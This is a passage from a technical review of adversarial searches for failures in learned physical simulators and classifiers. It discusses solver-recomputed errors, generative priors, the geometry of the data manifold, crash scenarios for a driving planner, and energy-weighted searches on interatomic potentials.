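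Most of the one-input successes are probably correct responses to a new velocity or temperature. The changed inputs are the kind of conditions the test set samples, where the average error is small. The four designs also responded alike. In the one-input successes at the 30% threshold, the predicted pressure moved by 61 to 73% on average and the three velocity components by 15 to 17%, 13 to 15% and 35 to 47%. Such agreement is expected if all four networks are following the same physics. By contrast, the predictions for the flux spikes are probably wrong, but those inputs describe states the exchanger could not be in.

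One of the paper's theorems points to the same problem. As a simulator's values and slopes approach the true ones, the measured damage approaches the exchanger's own sensitivity instead of zero. A simpler conclusion than the paper's is that the output change does not measure error, since even a perfect simulator's output would change a lot. The paper instead concludes that accurate simulators are inherently vulnerable. A simulator can also score well by ignoring an input that matters. POD-DeepONet's predictions are about a trillion times less sensitive to the heat flux than to the inlet conditions, which improves its score whether or not the real flow depends on the flux.

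The percentages also seem to come from two scales. The training pressures run from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, so two pressure fields within that range differ by at most 4% in pascals. A change of 61 to 73% that still passes the anomaly test makes sense only on the rescaled outputs, from −1 to 1, used to train the networks. A 70% change on that scale is at most about 1.4% of the pressure in pascals. The paper gives the 1.5% clean error in physical units. If the reported mean squared validation error of 0.012 to 0.014 is on the rescaled outputs, the clean error on that scale is at least 11%.

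Using the solver inside this search would have been impractical. At 45 minutes a run, 6,000 evaluations would take about six months for a single test input. Running the solver afterwards, once on each of the roughly 185 one-input successes at the 30% threshold, would show how many of them are errors and would take 6 to 12 days on one machine of the kind that produced the data.

### Searching with the recomputed answer

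Sun ran the solver as part of the search on three standard problems, each of which it solves in seconds or less. They are Burgers' equation, which describes a one-dimensional flow that forms steep fronts; Darcy's equation, which describes steady seepage through a porous material; and two-dimensional flow under the Navier–Stokes equations. For each problem, Sun searched with all three quantities and then judged every result by its true error. The mean squared errors on the first two problems were as follows.

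| Problem | Unchanged inputs | Search on output change | Search on distance from old answer | Search on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (50 inputs, in millionths) | 102.4 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 272.7 |
| Darcy (20 inputs, in ten-millionths) | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 7.38 |

On Burgers' equation, the searches that did not account for how the correct answer changed with the input found inputs on which the simulator was slightly more accurate than on the originals. These searches had found changes that strongly affect the flow itself, and the simulator predicted those effects correctly. On Darcy's equation, they raised the error by 34% and 8%, while the search on true error raised it nearly twelvefold. Sun also searched for predictions that violate Darcy's equation, a method that needs no solver, and this raised the error by about half.

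In the earlier Navier–Stokes example, a search on true error raised the loss from 34.82 to 263.9. With the same limit on the size of the change, the final loss over 20 inputs averaged 277 for that search, 119 for the search on output change and 70 for the search on distance from the old answer.

A gradient search needs both the correct answer, recomputed at every step, and the solver's gradient, which shows how that answer changes with the input. When Sun recomputed the answer but left out the gradient, the final error on Burgers' equation was 92.0 millionths, again below the error on unchanged inputs. Using both the solver and its gradient is slow. A search step on Burgers' equation took 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.005 seconds using a stored answer, and a 50-step search on one Navier–Stokes input took seven minutes.

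Recomputing the answer ensures that the error is genuine, but not that the input is realizable. On Burgers' equation and Navier–Stokes, the only limit was on the overall size of the change, and the search on true error chose visibly more rapid ripples than the other searches did. For Darcy's equation, Sun also restricted the search to switching grid points between two permeabilities, so every input remained a map of two materials. However, the switched points could be scattered singly, unlike the broad patches in the training data. Real ground might contain such a scatter, so it is harder to dismiss as unrealizable than a spike in the exchanger's heat flux.

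### Training on the solver's answers

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, a follow-up on Burgers' equation, three of the heat-exchanger researchers (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) did compare each prediction with the solver's answer for the changed input. They added a smooth bump to the starting velocity, up to 0.3 high and about 20 of the 64 grid points wide. The bump is much closer to a possible flow than a one-point spike, but at 30 to 60% of the usual peak it is not a small change.

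A standard simulator's error rose from 3.27% on unchanged inputs to 12.15% on changed ones, a factor of 3.7. The heat-exchanger study reported factors of 25 to 42. Recomputing the solver's answer cannot explain the whole gap, because the equation, the network and the kind of change also differ. But the 12.15% is an error in the simulator's physics, and the heat-exchanger study's 63% was not shown to be one. Roy and colleagues describe the heat-exchanger result as a prediction that diverges while the solver's answer barely moves. The study did not establish this, because it reported no solver run on a changed input.

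They then used the search to choose new training examples and labelled them with the solver's answers. With the total fixed at 600 solver runs, this reduced the error to 1.74% on changed inputs and 1.69% on unchanged inputs. Adding a layer before the main network to compress and reconstruct the input lowered the two errors to 0.83% and 1.21%. Mixing in training inputs with random bumps, also labelled by the solver, had given errors of 4.53% and 3.97%.

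Conventional adversarial training keeps the original label when the input changes. This suits a photograph with a little noise added, but changing a fluid's initial velocity also changes its final velocity, so the original label is no longer correct. Roy and colleagues did not test the original labels. Sun trained simulators on randomly changed inputs with either original or recomputed labels, then measured how much a search could raise the loss. On Burgers' equation, training with the original labels made the simulator more vulnerable, increasing the rise in loss from 0.009 to 0.043, while recomputed labels reduced it slightly, to 0.008. On Darcy's equation, both kinds of label helped, and the original labels did a little better, perhaps because random switches there barely change the correct answer.

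The final error of 0.83% in the follow-up needs some caution because it is lower than the 1.21% error on unchanged inputs. The allowed bumps include one of zero height, so a thorough search for the largest error could not end below the error on the same inputs left unchanged. Either the two figures come from different inputs, or the search stopped early, or it maximized something other than the true error. Roy and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran each method once, on one equation, and used the same type of search to choose the training examples and to test the finished simulator.

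## Searching inside a generative model of the data

For the heat exchanger, a formula turns one number, the peak flux, into a whole realizable heating profile. Most systems have no such formula. For example, nobody can write one for all the ways traffic might move through a junction. A generative model is a network that learns a substitute for the formula from data. It turns a short list of numbers into a full input, and an adversarial search can vary those numbers as it would vary the peak flux. A model used this way is called a generative prior.

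### Searching over latent vectors

The part of the model that produces inputs is the generator, G, and the short list of numbers it receives is the latent vector, z. In training, each coordinate of z usually comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and G learns to turn such vectors into outputs that resemble the data. The search is then

maximize ‖f(G(z)) − S(G(z))‖ over all z in Z,

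where f and S are the simulator and the solver, as before, and Z is a set of latent vectors, such as those whose coordinates all lie between −3 and 3. The admissible set consists of the outputs of G for these vectors. A gradient search works as it does on x, except that it also traces the gradient back through G to see which change to z would increase the error fastest.

Generators come in several designs. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each training input into a latent vector and a decoder reconstructs the input from it. After training, the decoder serves as G. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains G against a second network, which learns to distinguish G's outputs from real data. A normalizing flow can also run backwards, so it can calculate the probability density p(x) of any input.

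Some searches vary x directly and use the generative model only as a penalty. They can maximize the error plus λ log p(x), which discourages improbable inputs. For molecules, the energy can replace the learned density. Alternatively, they can subtract λ‖x − D(E(x))‖² from the error, where E is the encoder and D the decoder, because autoencoders usually reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly. A related penalty, based on denoising, can keep a planner close to familiar plans.

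A generative model can greatly change what a search returns. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) and *VeriFlow* (2024) both checked a digit classifier's confidence in its answers. The counterexamples found without a generative model were mostly random noise, while *VeriFlow* found atypical digits by using a flow model.

### Failures on a surface known exactly

If unrestricted searches return noise, accurate networks might fail only on noise, as several researchers proposed in the 2010s. They pictured realistic inputs as lying on a thin surface, often called the data manifold, within the space of all possible inputs, and the failures as lying off it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first known as *Adversarial Spheres*, using a problem whose data manifold they knew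 exactly.

Each input was a point in 500 dimensions at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the origin, and the network had to classify it by that distance. These two spheres contain every valid input, so a search that stays on one sphere cannot return an invalid input or change the correct answer. The search moved a point in the direction that increased the network's loss, rescaled it to its original distance from the origin, and repeated both steps up to 1,000 times.

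The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but the search found errors on the spheres. When the search started from random points on the inner sphere, the errors it found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors this rare can still be this close because the sphere has so many dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error has an upper limit of roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions,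 the search found no errors. Real data are less symmetrical than a sphere, and for handwritten digits the researchers could construct a set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay much farther away on average.

They also trained a simpler network whose errors they could read from its weights. After a rotation of the input, it places a point on the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1.

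The network classifies every valid input correctly only if each coefficient α lies between 0.59 and 1. If α₁ is 1.1, for example, the network misclassifies the inner-sphere point that has all its length along the first axis, because the sum is 1.1, which exceeds 1. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. A network trained on a million points made no errors on 20 million test points, even though most of its coefficients were outside the correct range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number). With 50 million training points, all the coefficients were within the range.

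Training on average error can even create such failures. When the researchers started this network with all its coefficients correct, further training lowered its average loss but raised its worst-case loss, and errors reappeared after 1,000 steps. Learned simulators are usually trained on average error too, and errors from their many inputs could cancel in a similar way.

### Failures on a learned surface

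Nobody knows the exact surface for real images, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, learned an approximate one. They trained a separate generator, which combined a VAE with a GAN, for each class of handwritten character, item of clothing or face. The search started from the latent vector of a real image and could change each coordinate by up to 0.3. For comparison, they ran a search that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. They also made a dataset with a known surface by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts.

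The pixel search moved images off the surface at almost a right angle. On the font data, the valid letter nearest to a changed image was almost always the original letter. The latent search succeeded less easily, but its changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

As the number of training images grew from 250 to 40,000, test error and the success rate of the latent search both fell, but the success rate of the pixel search barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that failures on the surface are simply test errors. This agrees with the sphere experiment, where the errors were real but too rare for random testing to find.

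However, the learned surfaces were imperfect. Some generated letters were not quite valid, and most of the faces the search found were unrealistic. Training on the failures the latent search found substantially reduced test error for fonts but helped little for clothing, where the generator was a worse approximation.

In 2018 it was still unclear how much such failures mattered for large image classifiers. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran both kinds of search on larger networks, including one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. Each cell below gives the accuracy under the pixel search, then under the latent search.

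| Training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photos | ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% / 10.7% | 5.4% / 3.4% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| With pixel-search failures | 95.5% / 15.5% | 50.2% / 8.5% | 38.9% / 7.2% |
| With latent-search failures | 2.1% / 96.8% | 3.2% / 26.7% | 0.0% / 27.5% |
| With both | 95.7% / 96.0% | 49.8% / 28.5% | 37.9% / 20.5% |

For ordinarily trained networks, the latent search does more damage only on CIFAR-10, and by just two percentage points, although Xiao and colleagues say it is the more damaging search. Their stronger result is that training against one search gives little protection against the other. If this carries over to learned simulators, a simulator trained to withstand small arbitrary changes to its input could still be inaccurate under larger, more realistic ones.

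The two searches had limits in different units, so their accuracies cannot be used to judge which direction lowers accuracy more for a change of a given size. To compare directions, Xiao and colleagues set the same pixel-distance limit for changes along the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most and along the 500 in which they vary least. Changes along the first set reduced accuracy to 12%, and changes along the second reduced it to 22%.

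### Two clusters and the gap between them

A generator G can produce inputs that lie between two kinds of real input. Suppose every pipe in a plant has a bore of either 19 to 21 mm or 39 to 41 mm, and a learned simulator takes the bore as an input. Let the latent vector be a single number z. If G is continuous and gives 20 mm for one value of z and 40 mm for another, it must give 30 mm for some value in between, even though no pipe in the plant has that bore.

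Training can make the crossing steep but cannot remove it. Suppose that G rises from 19 to 21 mm as z goes from −3 to −0.01, then to 39 mm by z = 0.01, and then slowly to 41 mm at z = 3. Only about 0.8% of random latent values give a bore in the gap, so an engineer who checks 100 samples may well see none. An adversarial search is much more likely to reach the gap, because the simulator was never trained on a 30 mm pipe and its error could be largest there. The search would then report a spurious failure.

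A penalty on improbable latent values makes this worse, because z = 0 is the most probable value and gives exactly 30 mm. It would help to penalize low density of the bore itself, which is the density of z divided by the slope of G. At z = 0, the bore's density is 0.4 divided by 900 mm per unit of z, or about 0.0004 per mm, compared with an average of about 0.25 per mm inside the two real ranges.

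G could avoid the gap by producing only the narrow pipes, but then the search would miss every failure in the wide ones. A better solution is to add a switch k that is either 0 or 1 and set the bore to 20 + 20k + t, with t between −1 and 1. The search then runs once for each k and covers both ranges but not the gap between them. This works only if someone knows how many separate pieces the data have.

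Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, proved a general version of this limit. If the data form several well-separated pieces and the latent distribution is a mixture of fewer normal distributions, no continuous generator can reproduce the number of pieces, whatever the training method. Some inputs will then be fairly probable under the generator but improbable under the real data. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in small steps, has the same limit if it runs as a continuous map from the starting noise to the output.

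The researchers demonstrated the effect on three sets of points, which lay along two crescents, three spirals and two circles. Flow models with too few latent clusters connected the separate pieces, while models with the right number generally kept them apart. The researchers then moved points 0.2 off the curves and searched each model for the nearest valid point. Using the right number of clusters reduced the average error from 0.65 to 0.15 for the crescents, from 1.52 to 0.44 for the spirals and from 0.70 to 0.18 for the circles. Part of this gain came from starting a search in every cluster, which the other models did not allow.

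### Unfamiliar inputs with a high likelihood

The density penalty works for the pipes because the density is accurate, but learned densities of complicated data can be badly misleading. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow model on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind it was trained on.

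Likelihood is given here in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on house numbers, a difference of about 3,300 bits over a whole image. A flow trained on pictures of clothing averaged 2.96 bits on new clothing pictures and 1.83 on handwritten digits. VAEs and a model that predicts images pixel by pixel also assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

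*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) summarizes one explanation, which is that the unfamiliar data have the same mean as the training data but vary less, so they sit in the middle of the training distribution.

An input can have a high density under a generative model and still be unlike real data. For 100 independent measurements, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest when all 100 are zero. The natural logarithm of the density is about 50 higher there than for a typical sample, whose squared values add up to about 100. Yet a sample with all its values near zero will practically never occur. A density model of turbulent flow might similarly give a perfectly uniform flow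 a higher score than any turbulent state. A penalty on low likelihood would not exclude that flow, and could even steer the search toward it.

### Validity of generated tests

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) placed a decoder in front of the network they wanted to test, so existing tools could treat the two as a single network and search over latent vectors. They ran seven tools on a classifier of clothing images, using a tiny decoder with two latent dimensions and 24 hidden units. Most of the counterexamples found with the decoder looked somewhat like clothing, while those found without it looked like noise or blocks of pixels.

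Their results for DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images, show how much the choice of generator matters. They tested ten properties, such as a limit on sharp turns when a collision is unlikely, and ran the search five times for each.

| Generator | Runs that found a violation (of 50) | Properties violated (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 |
| VAE | 28 | 6 |
| GAN | 9 | 2 |

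At least four properties failed on images from the VAE but not on images from the GAN. Those violations may be spurious, or the GAN search may have missed them, and it is unclear from the counts which is true. Toledo and colleagues scored the realism of the images by how well another VAE could reconstruct them. Images found without a generator scored at most 0.11, while those found with one scored at least 0.42. But the scoring VAE may favour the kinds of image that another VAE tends to produce. On the clothing data, the counterexamples tended to score higher than real test images, so a high score cannot simply mean that an image is realistic.

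The size of the latent region also affects the search. A box that limits every coordinate to ±3 holds 99.5% of the latent distribution in two dimensions, but only about 25% in the 512 dimensions of the drone generators. With an eight-dimensional VAE for clothing, the search found 25 violations in a box limited to ±0.25 and 95 in one limited to ±1.25.

One of the verification tools also proved 25 problems (counting repeated runs) that it could not prove on the classifier alone, but these proofs cover only the images that the tiny decoder can produce. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) likewise argues that testing inside a generative model can find more meaningful faults but cannot guarantee safety.

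In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to label images from five test generators to check whether the images were valid. They compared these labels with the results of two automated checkers, which use a VAE's reconstruction of an image to decide whether it is valid. Among the generators, Sinvad searches a latent space, DLFuzz changes pixels, and DeepJanus edits a line drawing of a digit. The table uses the checker that agreed better with people.

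| Test generator | Images | Valid to the checker | Valid to people | Valid images with label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinvad | Handwritten digits | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad | House numbers | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad | ImageNet | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| DLFuzz | Handwritten digits | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| DLFuzz | House numbers | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| DLFuzz | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 95% |
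| DeepJanus | Handwritten digits | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| DeepJanus | House numbers | 1% | 61% | 9% |

Overall, the automated checkers agreed with people 78% of the time, but they accepted some invalid images and rejected some valid ones. On ImageNet, the VAE had learned so many small visual features that it could reconstruct almost anything, so the checker accepted patchworks that people did not recognise as objects. The 60% for Sinvad is 6 images out of 10, after Riccio and Tonella dropped those on which the two assessors disagreed. On house numbers, people could read many of DeepJanus's black-and-white digits, but the checker rejected them because the training photographs were in colour. A search filtered by these checkers would therefore let through spurious failures and discard real ones.

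The last column gives a reason for caution about latent search in particular. Sinvad started from images of a 5 and changed them until the classifier gave a different label. For house numbers, people agreed that the image still showed a 5 in only 9% of the valid cases, so most of the apparent failures may have been correct labels for the changed images. Stutz et al. and Xiao et al. tried to prevent this with generators tied to one class, but these can still produce ambiguous images. A search on a physical simulator avoids this problem if it recomputes the solver's answer for each input.

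People in this study judged whether an image was recognisable, which Riccio and Tonella distinguish from being realistic. Recognition would be an even weaker test of realizability for a pressure field or a temperature profile, so engineers would need a check based on physics.

### Crashes in a learned traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) combines a generative prior with hard physical constraints. Its method, STRIVE, tests a self-driving car's planner rather than a learned simulator. STRIVE takes a recorded traffic scene and changes how the other vehicles move over the next six seconds until one of them collides with the car.

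The generator is a VAE trained on recorded traffic, with a latent vector for each vehicle. Its decoder outputs accelerations, which a simple model of a steered vehicle converts to positions, so a car cannot jump sideways, even when its latent vector is improbable. The search minimizes the distance between the tested car and the vehicle closest to hitting it. It also penalizes improbable latent vectors, departures from the recorded scene, and vehicles that leave the road or hit each other.

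The training data contain no collisions, so a strong penalty on improbable driving made it hard for any vehicle to hit the tested car. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for the vehicle about to collide and kept it for the rest of the traffic. The search can then reach events that are absent from the data, but the learned model has the least influence on the vehicle that causes the crash.

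After finding a crash, STRIVE searches for a path that the tested car could have taken to avoid it, and discards the scenario if it finds none. The tests used fewer than 500 scenes, selected from 1,200 as promising. With a simple rule-based planner, the search for crashes raised the collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4%. STRIVE found an escape path in 86.8% of the crashes, so about 24% of the tested scenes gave a usable test.

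This filter selects crashes by whether a better planner might avoid them, not by whether they are realizable. Some real crashes are unavoidable, as when a driver is hit from behind with no way out. The escape search could also miss a path that exists, particularly because it prefers paths that the traffic model considers likely. Someone testing a learned traffic simulator would want to keep the unavoidable crashes, since the simulator should predict those correctly too.

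Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that used only the steering model to control one chosen vehicle. In crashes that both methods found, the attacking vehicle's acceleration averaged 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² without the learned model. The attacking vehicle left the drivable area in 10.8% of cases with STRIVE and 16.5% without the learned model. STRIVE's search could also select which vehicle would attack, so the learned model may not account for the whole difference.

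The scenarios exposed a real weakness in the planner, which could not change lanes. Adding them to the data used to tune its settings reduced its collision rate on separate generated scenarios from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary traffic from 4.6% to 6.0%. With separate settings for ordinary and dangerous situations, the collision rate was 54.3% on the generated scenarios and 4.6% on ordinary traffic.

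### Generative models of physical fields

The studies above searched images and traffic, but the same method could apply to physical fields. *pADAM* (2026) presents one diffusion architecture for learning several kinds of physics. Sun describes earlier generative models of fields, including turbulent flows, as tools for improving representations or the generated fields themselves. A search could use a diffusion model as a generative prior by varying the starting noise, generating a field from it, and comparing the simulator's prediction on that field with the solver's.

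Such a search would take a lot of computation, because every step would require running the full denoising process and the solver. One way to save time is to guide the search with quantities that depend only on the simulator, then run the solver once on each state found, as Dai and colleagues do for turbulence. The earlier results on Burgers' and Darcy's equations show the risk of leaving the solver out of the search.

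Known physics can be built into the generator, as STRIVE does with its steering model. For a two-dimensional incompressible flow, G could output a single smooth field ψ instead of the two velocity components, with the horizontal velocity set to ∂ψ/∂y and the vertical velocity to −∂ψ/∂x. Inflow and outflow then balance exactly for any ψ, although the flow might still never reach the resulting state.

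Rare states, such as a once-a-century flood, are harder to include because the training data may contain none. Engineers could relax the likelihood penalty, as Rempe and colleagues did for collisions. If a reference solver exists, they could instead run it from rare but possible starting conditions and add the results to the generator's training data.

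## Molecular models searched with an energy weighting

At a known temperature, the probability of each arrangement of a molecule's atoms follows from physics, so a generative model doesn't have to learn it from data. This probability is proportional to the Boltzmann weight, exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the arrangement, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. An adversarial search can use the weight to avoid arrangements that the molecule would almost never take up. This is difficult because the weight depends on the energy, which is the quantity that the learned simulator predicts.

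### Learned interatomic potentials

A learned interatomic potential is a network that predicts the total energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions. The slope of that energy gives the force on each atom. Repeatedly computing the forces and moving the atoms a small step produces a molecular dynamics simulation, which is a rollout of the learned potential. The reference solver is usually density functional theory (DFT), an approximate calculation of how the electrons behave.

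High-energy arrangements of a molecule's atoms are rare because the Boltzmann weight falls exponentially with energy. At room temperature, kT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), so an arrangement 3 kcal/mol above another is about 160 times less probable, and one 20 kcal/mol above it is about 500 trillion times less probable. Pressing two atoms together or pulling a bond apart can easily raise the energy by more than 20 kcal/mol, and randomly displacing the atoms tends to do one or the other. Training data contain few such arrangements, so a learned potential is likely to have large errors on them, and an unrestricted search would quickly find them.

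### Disagreement multiplied by probability

Running DFT at every step of a search would take too long. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, therefore replaced the error with the disagreement of an ensemble, a group of networks trained on different parts of the same data. If F_m(X) is the list of forces that network m predicts for arrangement X, and F̄(X) is the average over all M networks, the disagreement is the variance

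σ²(X) = 1/(M − 1) × Σ ‖F_m(X) − F̄(X)‖² / 3n,

where the sum runs over the networks and n is the number of atoms. The networks agree near the training data, which they have all fitted, and tend to diverge elsewhere.

Maximizing σ² alone would drive atoms into each other or far apart. A limit on the size of the displacement δ is a crude remedy, because moving a hydrogen atom 0.3 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre) along its bond costs much more energy than swinging it the same distance around the bond. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues multiplied the disagreement by the Boltzmann probability instead:

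maximize p(X + δ) σ²(X + δ) over δ, with p(X) = exp(−Ē(X)/kT) / Q.

Here Ē is the ensemble's average predicted energy, and Q is a sum of Boltzmann weights over the training data. Q stays constant during a search, so it does not affect where the maximum lies. The logarithm of the product is ln σ² − Ē/kT plus a constant. Energy therefore acts as a penalty, and kT sets its strength. A configuration with kT more energy than another scores at least as high only if its variance is at least e (about 2.7) times as large.

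After the search, DFT or another reference method computes the correct energies and forces for the arrangements found. These are added to the training data, the networks are retrained, and the cycle repeats. The reference calculations measure the potential's error on each arrangement found, but they do not directly guide the search.

### Ammonia

Ammonia is a pyramid with nitrogen at the top, and it can invert when the nitrogen passes through the plane of the three hydrogens. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues started with 78 arrangements displaced along the molecule's natural vibrations, trained five networks on them, and added 30 arrangements per round of searching. The first networks underestimated the energy barrier to inversion by about 1 kcal/mol. After one round, the error was below 0.25 kcal/mol, although the researchers had not put the inversion path into the training data.

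They then ran molecular dynamics at 500 to 1,000 kelvin (K). They counted a simulation as unstable if two hydrogen atoms came closer than 0.80 Å or moved more than 2.55 Å apart, or if the predicted energy fell below that of the molecule's most stable shape. The first networks never produced a stable simulation. After two rounds of searching, 83% of simulations were stable, compared with 63% for networks trained on randomly distorted arrangements. Some of this gap may come from the starting data. The paper suggests that the networks trained with the search were more accurate at low energies because their training sets contained the vibrational arrangements, which implies that the other networks' training sets did not.

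The energy weighting was also weak in this experiment. The search used kT = 20 kcal/mol (about 10,000 K) so that disagreement, rather than energy, would determine the result. In later rounds it returned arrangements with increasingly high energy, including some with the hydrogen atoms pushed together. The ammonia result is therefore better evidence for searching on disagreement than for using the Boltzmann weight to keep inputs physically realizable.

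### Rotating bonds in alanine dipeptide

Alanine dipeptide, a small model of a protein's backbone, changes shape mainly by rotating about two bonds. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues first searched by displacing all its atoms independently, with kT at 3 kcal/mol. This barely changed the two rotation angles, and the simulations became no more stable even though the training set had grown by about 20%. A large rotation requires many atoms to move together along arcs, but small independent displacements stretch bonds, and the energy penalty stops them before the molecule has turned far.

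They then let the search vary only the two angles and computed the atoms' positions from those angles. Rotations leave the bond lengths unchanged, so no choice of angles can break the molecule apart. Seven generations of networks trained this way gave much longer stable simulations, and adding three rounds of all-atom displacements afterwards lengthened them further.

Rotation can still push distant parts of the molecule into each other. The researchers discarded arrangements with extremely high energies, such as those above 200 kcal/mol, because they disrupted training. Simulations using the final networks were unstable when started from angles near (0, 0), where such collisions occur. The researchers argue that this hardly matters, since the learned energy barrier around the region is too high for an ordinary simulation to cross. This is reasonable for simulations that start elsewhere,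 but it assumes the learned barrier is in the right place.

### A double well with one side missing

The effect of temperature is easiest to see in the paper's artificial example, where a point moves in two dimensions with energy

E = 10x⁴ − 10x² + 2x + 4y².

Both minima lie on the line y = 0. Setting the slope 40x³ − 20x + 2 to zero gives a deep minimum near x = −0.75, a shallower one near x = 0.65, and the top of the barrier between them near x = 0.10. The initial training data included only points with an energy below −2, which all lie in the deep basin between x = −1 and about x = −0.38. The data therefore gave no indication that a second basin existed.

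| Position (y = 0) | True energy | Boltzmann weight relative to the deep minimum, kT = 5 | Same, kT = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −0.75, deep minimum | −3.96 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0.10, top of the barrier | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.0003 |
| x = 0.65, shallow minimum | −1.14 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| x = 1.2, outer wall | 8.74 | 0.08 | 10⁻¹¹ |

At kT = 5, the value used in the experiment, the search can select the shallow minimum if the disagreement there is about 1.8 times as large as at the competing point in the deep basin. At kT = 0.5, it would have to be about 280 times as large. A search at low temperature therefore misses the shallow basin, even though a real system at that temperature would sometimes visit it. Raising the temperature lets the search find the basin but also admits more of the outer wall. No single temperature admits every rare but possible state and excludes every practically impossible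 one.

In more than 100 repetitions, the search recovered the double well more accurately than random displacement did. Random displacement collected more data points, but its median final error was two to three times as large, and the median energy of its points was ten times as high. It needed displacements of up to 1.0 in each direction, because smaller ones often stayed in the first basin.

### Energies from the model under test

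The weights in the table use the true energy, which is unavailable during the search. The search instead uses the average energy predicted by the networks it is testing, so an error in those networks also distorts the admissible region.

Suppose a network continued the bottom of the deep basin as a parabola. The curvature there is about 48, so the network would predict an energy of about 43 at x = 0.65 instead of −1.14. At kT = 5, the second basin would then have a weight of 0.00008 instead of 0.57, about 7,000 times too small. The search would therefore give very little weight to the region where the network's error was largest. Networks need not extrapolate so steeply, and the search in the experiment did find the second basin, but the formula does not guarantee that it will.

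The opposite error makes impossible states look likely. If the network predicted an energy of −10 at x = 1.5, where the true energy is 31, the weight would be 3.3 instead of 0.0009, and the search would favor that point over the bottom of the real well. A similar error occurred in a one-dimensional version of the experiment. In the second and third generations, the predicted energy became negative far from the data, and the objective grew without limit in those directions. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of search steps, which limits how far a point can travel, so at that stage the step limit kept the search near realistic states, rather than the Boltzmann weight.

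Running the reference solver on the arrangements that the search returned exposes any impossible ones, but it does not reveal a real arrangement that the search passed over because its predicted energy was too high. Retraining may gradually correct that prediction if the search finds other arrangements similar enough to improve it.

### Reaching states by simulated motion

A search can also reach uncertain states by simulating the molecule's motion with an added force. Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials*, replaced the predicted energy E with E − τu, where u is the potential's uncertainty and τ sets the strength of the bias. The force on each atom is then the predicted force plus τ times the slope of the uncertainty, which pushes the molecule towards unfamiliar arrangements. They adjusted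 τ during the run to keep the added force at a fixed fraction of the predicted forces. For most of their results, they computed the uncertainty from how strongly a single network's output depends on its parameters, which avoids the extra computation of an ensemble.

The simulation stops when the uncertainty on any atom reaches a threshold, which works only if the uncertainty is large enough where the error is large. Raw uncertainties are often too small, so a simulation can enter unphysical regions before it stops. Zaverkin and colleagues multiplied the raw uncertainties by a factor computed from held-out data so that the scaled uncertainty falls below the true error at most 5% of the time. That guarantee holds for new data of the same kind as the held-out data, but the biased simulation is designed to move away from such data.

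They tested the method on alanine dipeptide, starting from a few randomly perturbed arrangements and adding more until the training set held 512. In the table, "coverage" is the share of possible combinations of the two bond angles that the simulations visited. The errors are for a separate simulation at 1,200 K.

| Simulations that supplied training data | Coverage | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (eV/Å) |
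|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K, no bias | 0.58 | 30.3 | 0.149 |
| 600 K, no bias | 0.89 | 26.0 | 0.116 |
| 1,200 K, no bias | 0.97 | 1.5 | 0.055 |
| 300 K, bias on all atoms | 0.87 | 5.1 | 0.082 |
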